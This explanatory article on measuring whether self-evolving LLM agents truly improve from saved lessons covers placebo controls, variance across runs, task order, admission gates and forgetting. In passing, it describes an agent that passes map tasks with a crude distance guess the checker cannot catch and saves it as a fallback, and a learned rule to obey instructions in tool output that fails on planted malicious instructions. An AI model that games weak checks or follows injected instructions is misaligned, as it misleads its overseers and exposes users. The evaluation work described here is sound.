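SkillOpt, which makes small edits to one instruction document, outperformed a no-learning agent in markets that looked familiar but did worse than it in markets that had changed. Switching off SkillOpt's lessons made almost no difference on average, probably because the gains and losses cancelled out. SkillBoost, which drafts several revisions and rejects those that do too much damage on earlier cases, improved on the no-learning agent in both kinds of market, but its gain in changed markets was only a third of its gain in familiar ones. Single-evidence memory, which can turn one episode into a rule, did worse than no learning in both. A refund agent that writes a rule after every correction could also do worse than one that never learns.

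For the shop, a near task might be a bundle return with different products, and a transfer task might be a bundle return through an online marketplace whose order records look different. The shop should report the two results separately, since an average would hide a case like SkillOpt's. It is hard to guess from EvoPathBench how large the gap between them would be in a shop, because its agents trade and learn from only five episodes.

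### A fair lessons-off version

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants, which handle messages, files and support tickets for one user. Their benchmark has 204 episodes across 26 families of tasks. Every episode starts in a fresh session, so the agent can remember only what it saved. The researchers ran each test episode with and without access to saved material, keeping the prompt, grader, tools and random seed the same. They also added control episodes in which they removed the earlier information or replaced it with irrelevant notes, outdated notes or the wrong skill. They credit a gain to the agent's learning only if it exceeds what such controls can produce.

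In the agent framework Hermes, all seven base models scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with their saved material than without it. With the base model MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes gained 0.13, but another framework, Agent-Zero, lost 0.08, mostly because it did much worse on simple memory tasks when its memory was on.

These gains are large partly because of how the tasks work. In one, a user corrects the date of a software freeze from 14 to 16 June and, in a later session, asks for a summary that includes the current freeze date. An agent without its notes can't know the answer. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether an agent saves, finds and updates what it needs. Gains were smaller on tasks where the agent had to reuse a procedure, which is closer to getting better at a job. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 for the models whose Hermes results Xue and colleagues break down.

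The gap between the scores with and without lessons can grow because the lessons-off version got worse. In the benchmark, Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that blocks an answer until the agent has consulted its memory, if the task seems to depend on earlier work. The score with memory on fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the score with memory off fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38, so the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.17. The memory-off score may have fallen further because the rule forced the agent to search for things that weren't there. An operator should always report both scores along with the difference, and check that the lessons-off version does about as well as an agent that never had a memory.

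A gain is more convincing if there is evidence that the agent used its lessons. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, had the same overall gain of 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57 on a measure of whether the agent had saved the right thing, retrieved it and applied it. The refund agent's task log allows a similar check. If the agent retrieved a relevant lesson on 25 of the 30 tasks that it solved with lessons but not without them, the lessons are a likely cause. Luck is a better explanation for most of the 30 if it retrieved a relevant lesson on only five.

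### Placebo lessons

When an agent retrieves a lesson and then succeeds, the lesson's content may not be the reason. A block of text headed "experience from similar tasks" might make an agent work more carefully, whatever the text contains. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with lessons in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They kept the heading and deleted the text, garbled key words, or replaced the lessons with unrelated statements such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" or with strings of symbols.

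One of the agents used ReasoningBank, a method that writes short general insights after each task and retrieves the most relevant ones later. Removing the insights lowered the agent's success rate on all four sets of web tasks. Replacing them with garbled text, irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference to the success rate, and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with four base models.

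Altering the raw records of past work, however, sharply reduced success. In a simulator of household tasks, a team of agents running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 75.4% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the steps in the team's records of its own earlier runs, success fell to 47.0%. With the model Qwen3-235B, swapping the example records for irrelevant ones cut success from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing the written insights with symbols left it at 77.6%.

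Drops of about 30 points are far too large to be noise, but the finding that written insights hardly matter is less certain. Ye and colleagues found that identical runs without memory differed by about three or four points on the same four sets of web tasks, so a modest benefit from the real text could easily have been missed. ReasoningBank also instructs the model to leave out website names and other specifics, so an insight like "refine the search if the results look wrong" adds little to what a base model already knows. The refund agent's rule about sharing a bundle discount contains a fact about the shop that no base model could guess, so a placebo would probably do much worse than the rule.

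Agents sometimes follow a written lesson and fail because of it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a customer asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent followed a remembered tip not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and the evaluator marked its answer wrong. Without the tip, the agent opened the order, found $350.42 for the goods and $15.00 for shipping, and passed. On the shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only without insights, 45% of its failures with insights happened because the insights distracted it from the customer's goal. Another 32% came from wrong assumptions about the website, and the rest from jumping to conclusions.

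To run a placebo test on the refund agent, the operator makes a third copy of the snapshot and replaces each lesson with one of the same length and form from an unrelated job, such as a hotel's rule about late check-out. The agent receives each replacement when it would have received the original. If this copy succeeds on 73% of the tasks, compared with 72% for the lessons-off copy and 78% for the full agent, then about five points of the six-point gain depend on what the lessons contain. If the placebo copy also reached 78%, the shop could get the same benefit from a fixed paragraph of text. Differences of this size are uncertain with only 200 tasks, so a placebo test needs more tasks or repeats than the basic comparison.

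### Why one learning run is not enough

The interval of −0.7 to 12.7 points applies to one lesson store. It accounts for luck in which 200 tasks the operator drew, but the agent was tested with the same store on all of them, and it wrote that store over one spring. If the kettle had come back a week later, or the agent had misread one early correction, the store would have been different. The test is a sound basis for keeping or discarding this snapshot, but it can't show how the agent would do if it started learning again, for example in a second shop.

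Lin and colleagues ran one SkillBoost snapshot 50 times on a near episode and 50 times on a transfer episode. It beat the agent that never learned in 43 of the near runs, by an average of 0.817. On the transfer episode it did worse than that agent in 48 of the 50 runs, by an average of 1.860, even though SkillBoost's transfer gain across all streams was positive. The repeats leave little doubt that this snapshot hurt performance on that episode, but they don't measure the effect of other SkillBoost snapshots, which usually help.

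Ye and colleagues at Salesforce directly measured how much learning runs differ from one another. They tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, a method that writes step-by-step workflows after successful tasks and loads all of them for every task. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and worked through three benchmarks of web tasks: WebArena (812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and the software platform GitLab), VisualWebArena (910 tasks) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). After each task, the memory-writing model received the pass or fail result from the benchmark's own checker, which is better feedback than most agents get. The researchers ran each method on each benchmark three times, starting each run with an empty memory store.

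The benchmarks divide into 12 groups of tasks, giving 24 comparisons across the two methods. Scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 comparisons, less in five, and by the same amount in two. Some increase is expected, since a lucky or unlucky early result changes the lessons and so affects everything after it. But three runs give only a rough idea of spread, and the pattern was weaker with other base models. With those models, the researchers tested only ReasoningBank, on WebArena's six groups in two different task orders. It increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With all three models, identical runs can end far apart, by as much as 13 points in one group.

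One lesson from the map tasks shows how runs can diverge. The route page didn't always load, so when the agent had to say whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport, it took the two places' coordinates from the page's address. It calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads, and answered yes. The answer passed because the checker only looked for the word "yes", and the agent saved the method as "a robust routing fallback". Whether a run picked up this lesson was largely a matter of chance, and runs that picked it up earlier retrieved it more often. On the map tasks, the best and worst ReasoningBank runs differed by 8.3 points, compared with 2.8 for runs without memory, and the average ReasoningBank score was 4.6 points lower. The lesson may have contributed to both the wider spread and the lower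 average.

### How many learning runs

On the GitLab tasks, the standard deviation of the scores across runs was 3.34 points with ReasoningBank and 1.98 without memory. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√((3.34² + 1.98²) / n)

With three runs of the agent with its lessons and three without, the standard error of the difference in average score is 2.24 points. The 95% margin is about three times the standard error, rather than the usual two, because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviations precisely. A gain would have to reach about 7 points to be distinguishable from noise. With ten runs of each, it would have to reach 2.6 points.

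Those margins are a little too small. The best and worst of the three runs without memory were 4.44 points apart, so the usual formula gives a standard deviation of at least 2.22. The published 1.98 must come from dividing by three, the number of runs, instead of two. The last column corrects for this.

| Runs of each version | Smallest gain that stands out, from the published figures | The same, corrected |
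|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Even these figures are optimistic for planning, because a test will miss a true gain of that size about half the time. Ten runs with the lessons and ten without would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 4.5 points.

ReasoningBank's gain on GitLab tasks was 5.4 points over three runs, which is within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues later added three more runs of each version, and the gain over all six was 4.6 points, with a margin of about 3.3. That is fairly good evidence of a gain on GitLab tasks, but they are only one of six groups in WebArena, so chance may still have played a part. Over all 812 tasks, six runs gave a gain of 1.4 points. If ReasoningBank made no difference, a gap that large would still turn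 up about 7% of the time.

A shop can replay the spring's requests to ten fresh copies of the agent in a test environment. Each copy starts with an empty store, learns from the same requests and then takes the same 200 held-out tasks. A new copy may make different mistakes, so the clerks' old corrections won't always fit, and the grader has to judge what each copy actually did. The cost may be modest. One pass through WebArena's 812 tasks cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so ten runs with memory and ten without would come to a little over $500.

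Suppose the ten copies beat the lessons-off version by 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, −1 and −4 points. The average is 3.8, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 6.6 for these 200 tasks. Learning helps on average, but two of the ten copies did worse than the lessons-off version. The shop will run only one copy in live use, so it needs to test that copy's lessons rather than rely on the average.

### The order of tasks

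Ye and colleagues also changed the order of the tasks. Earlier studies had followed the benchmarks' numbering. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, an agent without memory passed about 75% of the first tasks and fewer than 40% of those after about number 150. An agent that learns in the numbered order can build up its lessons on easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones.

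The table gives average success rates over three runs, in per cent.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |

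On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory when the tasks came in the usual order, but an average of 4.5 points lower when they came in random order. The 1.5-point gain was within the noise, but the loss appeared in both shuffles and with both methods. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReasoningBank matched the agent without memory in the usual order and fell 3.6 points below it in the first shuffle. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in random order. The easy tasks at the start of the usual order could plausibly explain the WebArena result, but the researchers didn't test a hard-to-easy order or isolate difficulty in any other way.

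Vague feedback seems to be part of the problem. The memory-writing model wasn't told, for example, that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending APIs the agent couldn't call. When Ye and colleagues gave the memory-writing model the checker's criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions, ReasoningBank's scores in the two random orders rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points but stayed below the score without memory.

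The order of episodes can also change which method looks best, so a result from one order may not hold in another. Lin and colleagues gave agents the same five trading episodes in three orders. In the original order, SkillOpt's gain over an agent that never learned was +5.615 and SkillBoost's was −0.205. In reverse order, SkillOpt's gain was −3.852 and SkillBoost's was +5.887.

A replay should therefore run the shop's requests in several different sequences. Shuffling them completely would be unrealistic, because the agent might get a complaint about May's returns policy before the policy exists. Shuffling only within each week, or within each period when the rules stayed the same, varies which requests the agent happens to see first but keeps the weeks or periods in sequence.

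The gain from lessons also depends on how well the agent performs without them. ReasoningBank's developers reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same number of tasks, Ye and colleagues' newer agent scored 55.3% with no memory. A stronger agent can already do much of what it could learn from the lessons, so an operator who upgrades the base model can't assume that the old gain still holds. People pass about 78% of WebArena tasks, so the newer agent still had room to improve.

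### EvoLib's gains and their controls

Other tests have found clearer benefits. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) describes Microsoft's *EvoLib*, a method that keeps a library of skills from successful attempts and insights from mistakes. The agent solves a task using a sample of entries from the library, writes new entries and merges them with similar old ones. Each entry then gains or loses weight according to how much it helped with the task and how much it contributed to useful later entries. The agent doesn't need to be told whether its answers were right, so it works with less information than the agents in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

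Microsoft tested EvoLib on mathematics problems, programming tasks that reward efficient code, and long tasks in which the agent explores an environment. On all three kinds of task, EvoLib scored higher at most computation budgets than other memory methods and methods that spend extra computation on each task separately. The comparison with the extra-computation methods is a strong control, because extra computation alone can't explain the gain.

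Microsoft also ran a mixed set of tasks in several random orders. EvoLib's performance was stable across orders and better than that of the other memory methods, so starting with easy tasks is unlikely to explain its gains. Neither control shows how much the gains depend on the library's contents. Measuring that would require a placebo library of the same size. Testing a frozen library on tasks from outside the stream would also be useful, because an agent that scores well while learning may have picked up many lessons that apply only to the tasks in the stream.

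EvoLib's results are compatible with the losses on WebArena because the tasks are different, and EvoLib merges and reweights its entries, while ReasoningBank mostly adds new ones. A lesson like the haversine trick might lose weight in EvoLib's library, or it might gain weight because it sometimes led to answers that passed. Running both methods on the same web tasks, in the same random orders and with ten runs of each, would show whether the way an agent maintains its lessons explains the different results.

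## Deciding whether to admit a new lesson

The tests so far evaluate a whole lesson store. But the refund agent writes new lessons every night, and a bad one can affect customers the next morning. An operator can require each new lesson to pass a test, called a gate, before the agent may use it in live work.

*WikiSkill* (2026), a method for turning an agent's experience into skills, scores every revised set of skills on the same validation tasks and keeps a revision only if it beats the best score so far. This rule can accept a revision that makes the agent worse at things it used to do well, because the average score can still rise. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage under a rule that accepts any edit with a higher average. Across five benchmarks and four base models, the accepted edits caused the agent to fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it had already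 solved.

### Lessons as hypotheses

Lessons can do harm partly because of how agents phrase them. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) let an agent write free-form lessons after its tasks. Many of these lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt performance on tasks that only looked similar, and broad lessons did the most harm. The paper's method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, therefore makes the agent state each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts.

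Suppose the refund agent had worded its lesson from the kettle return too loosely (an invented example, like all its figures):

| Part | The agent's lesson |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer returns some of the items in a discounted order |
| Change in behaviour | Share the discount among all the items in proportion to their prices |
| Expected effect | The refund equals the item's price minus its share of the discount |
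| Check | The payment record matches the amount a clerk worked out from the order |

The lesson works for bundle discounts but gives the wrong refund when the shop has marked down a single item. Suppose a customer buys a kettle for 40 and a toaster for 60, with 20 off the toaster alone. If she returns the kettle, she should get 40 back. The lesson splits the discount in proportion to price, so it takes 8 off the kettle and refunds 32. The lesson would have its expected effect, but the customer would lose 8, so the check has to compare the refund with the clerk's figure rather than with the lesson's own formula.

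### Testing the hypothesis

A temporary version of the agent tries out the lesson while the live store stays as it was. The current agent attempts the same tasks without the lesson. By default there are 40 tasks, in three sets:

- Eight tasks that the lesson should help. They meet its condition but differ from the original case in wording or details.
- Sixteen tasks that could expose an overly broad lesson. Some lie near the edge of the condition, and others look like the original case but need different behaviour.
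- Sixteen tasks that the agent has already solved.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the gate calculates three numbers:

gain = average change in score on the tasks the lesson should help

failure rate = share of look-alike tasks where the score falls or the expected effect is missing

damage = average loss of score on solved tasks, with any gains counted as zero

To be admitted, a lesson must have a gain of at least 0.03, a failure rate of at most 0.05 and damage of at most 0.01. If the agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, a single failure among the 16 look-alikes gives a failure rate of 6.3%, which exceeds the limit. The lesson must then add at least one success among the eight tasks it should help and do no harm on the other 32.

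If a lesson helps enough but fails elsewhere, the system looks for a narrower condition that would exclude the failures. It gets one attempt at this. The refund lesson might go through the gate like this:

| | First wording | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it should help, solved without it | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| The same tasks, solved with it | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Failures on look-alike tasks | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
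| Solved tasks broken | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Decision | Narrow the condition | Admit |

All four failures under the first wording involve a discount on a single item. The new condition requires that the invoice list a bundle discount covering the returned item and that the customer keep part of the bundle. The second round uses new tasks because the old ones were used to write the new condition.

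Tang and colleagues describe a calendar lesson that was similarly fixed by narrowing it. The first version was to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It failed on 3 of 16 look-alikes because it also applied when users wanted to cancel an event, create a second one or change only a reminder. The narrower version required an explicit request to change the time of exactly one matching event. This eliminated the failures but reduced the gain from 10.4% to 7.6%. Narrowing could not fix another lesson, which was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output. That lesson helped with several tasks but failed on 5 of 16 look-alikes, which included planted malicious instructions.

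### How well the gate worked

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model, Tang and colleagues report a failure rate on look-alike tasks of 5.0% with the gate and 11.6% for ACE, a method that edits a playbook without it. Regression damage was 1.3% with the gate and 3.3% for ACE. Harmful lessons, meaning those that lowered performance on held-out tasks, made up 3.6% of the lessons the gate admitted and 7.9% of those ACE admitted.

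The look-alike tasks seem to prevent the most harm. Removing them raised the share of harmful lessons to 10.6%, compared with 8.1% when the researchers removed the solved tasks and 9.4% when they replaced the programmed checks with a language model's judgement. In one run, the gate admitted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain but failed 22.8% of their look-alike tasks on average. A gate that considered only the gain would have admitted both groups.

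The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern. The 104 admitted lessons had an average failure rate of 1.3%, which is impossible with 16 look-alikes and a 5% limit, so that run presumably used other settings. In a breakdown by task type, the share of harmful lessons ranges from 1.9% to 13.1% and is above 3.6% for 10 of the 14 types. The breakdown may cover lessons before the gate filtered them.

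Sixteen tests are also too few to show that a lesson is safe. Even if the lesson passes all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The operator would need 59 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a rule that admits a change only if the low end of the estimated gain and the high end of the estimated damage are both acceptable. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a rule of this kind, but their standard gate uses the plain averages. For the refund agent, the stricter rule makes sense for lessons that affect large payments, while a lesson about greetings could pass with less evidence.

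### Improvements that a gate rejects

Lin and colleagues report less favourable results on EvoPathBench, their trading benchmark. They compared open admission with safeguarded admission, which requires an improvement on validation episodes and limits regressions. They then tested all the candidates, including those the gate had rejected, on unseen episodes.

| Result | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
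| Harmful updates admitted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Admitted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harm, but validation results predicted results on unseen episodes no better than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards work mainly by admitting fewer updates. In a related comparison, the share of updates admitted fell by 61 percentage points. If harmful updates are counted as a share of all decisions, as missed improvements seem to be, then admissions fell proportionally more than harm did, and the average admitted update was no safer than before. Admitted updates were more likely to help, however, so the gate seems to have been better at removing useless updates than harmful ones.

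The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tang and colleagues count the harm among admitted lessons but do not report how many rejected ones would have helped, so a gate with a low harm rate in their study could still miss many improvements by Lin and colleagues' measure. Tang and colleagues' tests are also more informative, because they design look-alikes for each lesson and can often check the answer exactly, for example in a database. A trading result depends partly on luck, and good results in earlier episodes may not carry over to a changed market.

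Even in the trading benchmark, the safeguards did better than open admission. They raised the average gain by 0.368 in familiar markets and 1.420 in changed ones, and they reduced forgetting. Rejecting some good updates may have done less harm than admitting the bad ones.

Noise can cause many of the mistaken rejections. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a gate rejected two of three updates in one round after they scored −10.4 and −6.2 points. On a separate, frozen set of tasks, all three updated versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the agent's starting memory. Rejected updates broke previously solved tasks about as often as chance alone would.

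A change in the rules can also make a gate reject the right lesson. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, the market had started to work differently. A candidate skill raised the score on the new task by 12.141 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.936, so a limit on regressions ruled it out. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, a correct new lesson will seem to break every solved case in which the agent accepted a return on day 20. The clerks need to re-mark those cases before the gate uses them again.

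The shop can estimate how many useful lessons its gate rejects by keeping rejected lessons in a separate file and retesting a random few each month on new cases. If a third of those help, the gate is too strict or its tests are too noisy.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose the refund agent drafts four versions of a lesson and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Even if none has any effect, their measured gains will differ by chance. In the earlier invented test on 200 tasks, the gain had a standard error of 3.4 points. With independent errors of that size, the best of four useless lessons will appear to gain about 3.5 points on average, and the best of ten about 5.2. Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. It also affects useful lessons, because the version with the highest score tends to be a good one whose score was also raised by chance.

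Lin and colleagues saw signs of this when they raised the number of candidates from one to four. The best available candidate improved by 0.496, but the gate did not reliably select it, and the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one widened by 0.163. The gain in familiar markets rose by 0.186, while the gain in changed markets fell by 1.463.

Another problem with WikiSkill's rule is that a lucky score becomes the threshold later revisions must beat. A lucky score on one night could admit a useless lesson and then block useful ones for weeks. Rerunning the current version alongside each candidate avoids this.

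Wang and colleagues use a paired comparison, like the earlier test with and without lessons. A task that only the candidate solves is a win, and one that only the current version solves is a loss. If the candidate makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so w or more wins among m wins and losses have the probability

p = P(at least w heads in m fair coin tosses)

Five wins and three losses give p = 0.36, so a useless lesson would do this well more than a third of the time. Eight wins and no losses give p = 0.004. A rule based on the simple average would accept both. The operator can also count each loss as heavily as two wins, so that wins must make up more than two thirds of the total. The test then replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads two thirds of the time, and eight wins and no losses give p = 0.04.

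Wang and colleagues' gate combines this test with a limit on regressions. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of base model and benchmark, and on average it scored 8.73 points higher than the simple gate. The task-by-task comparison accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the significance test for the rest. These scores are better evidence for the gate than its low regression rates are, because the gate limits regressions directly.

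The coin-toss probability applies to one candidate tested once. If the operator tries four useless lessons and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 19% chance that at least one passes. A simple remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and then test it alone on a new set. The second score is the one to report because it has no selection bias.

### Using the same test set repeatedly

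A gate that runs every night on the same tasks gradually becomes less useful, even if the agent can't read those tasks. The gate keeps lessons that happen to suit the tasks and discards the others, and the agent builds its next lessons on the ones that were kept. After a few months, the stored lessons suit the test set better than they suit the shop's customers.

Sometimes a lesson leaks an answer directly, for example by giving the correct refund for order R-20614. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate agent to look for updates that copy failed queries and their correct answers into the agent's files, and rejects them. This check won't catch the slower kind of leak, in which no single lesson contains an answer.

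In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the error can become. They created random data with 10,000 attributes and labels unrelated to them, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. An analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in a training set of 10,000 examples and kept those that also did so in a holdout set of the same size. When the analyst combined 500 of these attributes to predict the labels, the accuracy was over 63% on the same holdout set but 50% on new data.

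Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. The analyst submits a result from the training set, and the algorithm computes the same quantity on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the result holds up. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. This prevented the false 63% in the experiment on random data, and in a second experiment the analyst could still find attributes that did predict the label.

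A simpler version, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. It limits both the number of questions and the number of times it returns the rarer answer. The analyst learns little from a long run of identical answers and gets most of the information from the exceptions. A gate that admits few lessons can treat "admit" as the rare answer.

The guarantees need more data than a small shop is likely to have. Suppose the shop tests 90 lessons in a quarter and wants at most a 5% chance of admitting any useless one. Using the win-and-loss count, it would need results like these:

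| How the shop uses the test set | Wins needed if there are no losses |
|---|---|
| One lesson, tested once | 5 |
| 90 lessons, all written before the first result | 11 |
| 90 lessons, written one by one after earlier results, with a stop after three admissions | 26 |

The second row divides the 5% among 90 tests. The third row applies Dwork and colleagues' formula for SparseValidate, which also allows for every sequence of verdicts the agent might have seen. Its requirement covers the worst case, but few single lessons could come close to meeting it on 200 tasks. In the earlier example, the agent's whole store had only 30 wins, against 18 losses.

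For most operators, replacing the tasks is more practical. The refund agent has plenty of new requests to draw on, so the main work is for clerks to settle the correct results. The shop could replace its nightly test tasks every month and keep a separate final set that it uses four times a year, on dates fixed in advance. The nightly gate should report only whether a lesson passed, since the agent could use detailed scores or a list of failed cases to write lessons that fit the test. Even if every test is new, when useless lessons each have a 5% chance of passing, about four or five out of 90 will get through. The final set is meant to detect their combined effect.

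### Lessons that fail together

Two good lessons can conflict. In the shop's bundle offer, a kettle at 40 and a toaster at 60 cost 80 together, so a customer who returns the kettle should get 32. Lesson A is to subtract the kettle's share of the discount, which is 8. Lesson B is to start from the discounted price on the invoice, which is 32. The agent refunds the right amount with either lesson alone, but with both it starts from 32, subtracts another 8 and pays 24.

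*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) followed an agent through five rounds of learning on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks. The agent's success rate rose while it had few skills, then fell back to roughly its first-round level. Every skill came from a task the agent had completed. The paper proposes keeping new skills in storage, hidden from the agent, and admitting them through two gates. The first gate checks a skill's format, tests it alone on held-out tasks and uses a language model to look for invented or contradictory advice. The second gate builds the set of skills the agent can use step by step, based on how well they perform together.

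A factorial test finds conflicts by trying every combination. For lessons A and B, the shop could run four copies of the agent on the same bundle returns:

| | Without lesson B | With lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Without lesson A | 60% | 78% |
| With lesson A | 80% | 55% |

The interaction is the result with both lessons, minus the results with each one alone, plus the result with neither:

55 − 80 − 78 + 60 = −43 points

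If the lessons worked independently, an agent with both would succeed on 98% of these returns. It succeeds on 55%, a lower rate than with no lessons. The shop should keep one of them or merge them into a single rule.

A leave-one-out test takes less compute. The operator tests the full store, then retests it with each lesson removed in turn. Here, removing A raises success from 55% to 78%, and removing B raises it to 80%, so the test detects the conflict. But each lesson looks harmful, and an operator who deleted both would be back at 60%.

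Leave-one-out tests can also make useful lessons look worthless. If two lessons give the same advice, removing either one changes nothing, because the agent still has the other. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports a similar result. The researchers removed five procedure skills from one admitted package, then the two others, then only the largest skill. The held-out result changed by between −2.3 and +1.7 points, which is within the noise, and every reduced version still did better than the starting memory. No single skill was responsible for the gain, but an operator who deleted them all because of these results might lose the whole gain.

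Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten lessons have 1,024 combinations. The task log can shorten the list, because lessons that the agent never retrieves together are unlikely to conflict. For the rest, the operator can switch each lesson on or off at random for every test task, so that one set of runs tests them all. With 800 tasks and a success rate near 75%, the standard error is about three points for the average effect of one lesson and about six for an interaction between two, so measuring an interaction with the same precision takes about four times as many tasks. The optimizer's curse also applies to a search through many combinations, so the winning set of lessons needs a separate test on new tasks before it is deployed.

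## Checking that earlier abilities survive new lessons

A lesson can pass its gate and still do harm weeks later. The refund agent might learn to handle gift cards in April and lose the ability by June, after sixty nightly updates that each looked harmless. The gate compares tonight's store with last night's on a handful of solved tasks, so it will miss a loss of a third of a point per night, which adds up to ten points in a month. To find such losses, the operator has to retest the agent on old kinds of task.

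### How an agent forgets when its weights don't change

Researchers first saw this problem in neural networks. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so training it on a new task changes weights that older tasks depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, defines *catastrophic forgetting* as a substantial loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. The usual remedies are mixing old examples into the new training and penalising changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

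The refund agent's weights never change, so it can't forget in this way. But it can lose abilities that it owes to its lessons, and its lessons can interfere with things the base model does well. This can happen in several ways (the examples are invented):

- **Overwriting.** A nightly revision merges the gift-card rule into a general note on payments and drops the exception that made it useful.
- **Crowding out.** The agent sees at most five lessons per task. After it writes eight notes on gift wrapping, the gift-card rule no longer makes the top five.
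- **Overreach.** A new rule about damaged goods also comes up when a parcel is merely late.
- **Corruption.** A revision turns a correct calculation into a wrong one.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) reports overwriting and a form of crowding out in agents with a fixed base model. The agents called software functions to serve users. In the first 50 tasks, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next 50, users supplied everything and the benchmark penalised needless questions. After each block of 50, the researchers froze the agent and ran it eight times on every held-out task. The table shows success on held-out tasks with missing details.

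| Method | Before learning | After learning to ask | After the second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which rewrites a shared section of the instructions | 53.8% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| ReasoningBank, which retrieves the most similar stored insight | 53.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% |
| Meta-Harness, which edits instructions, files and code | 53.8% | 63.3% | 65.3% |

GEPA lost most of its gain because the second block's rules replaced the first block's in the same text. ReasoningBank still had its old insights, but requests with a missing detail look much like complete ones, so its search often retrieved the wrong insight. Meta-Harness may have kept its gain partly because it never learned the new habit, as it finished 2.0 points below its starting score on the second kind of task.

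Lessons can also damage abilities that the agent hasn't practised yet. After learning from simulated science experiments, GEPA scored 5.5 points below its starting level on function-calling tasks it had not yet reached. The refund agent should therefore keep retesting the requests it handled well before it had any lessons.

*Decision Context* (2026), a study of rules for steering agents, recommends learning only from failures and corrections, so that new rules don't change behaviour that is already correct. In Anthropic's tests, a similar restriction removed most of the gains that two Claude models got from memory.

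### Backward transfer

*Backward transfer* measures how later learning affects earlier abilities. Suppose the refund agent spends a month each on bundle returns (family A), gift cards (family B) and damaged goods. At the end of each month, the operator tests a snapshot on held-out tasks. These are invented success rates:

| Family | After month 1 | After month 2 | After month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
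| A, bundle returns | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| B, gift cards | Not yet learned | 70 | 72 |

For each family, the operator subtracts the score just after the agent learned it from the final score, then averages the results:

backward transfer = [(70 − 80) + (72 − 70)] / 2 = −4 points

The average leaves out damaged goods, because no later lessons could have affected them. A negative result means later lessons hurt earlier abilities on average, and a positive one means they helped. The average here is −4, but bundle returns fell by ten points, so the operator should also report the change for each family.

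Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, apply the same idea to single tasks and add a measure of forgetting:

forgetting = average of (best result on a task since the agent met it − result now)

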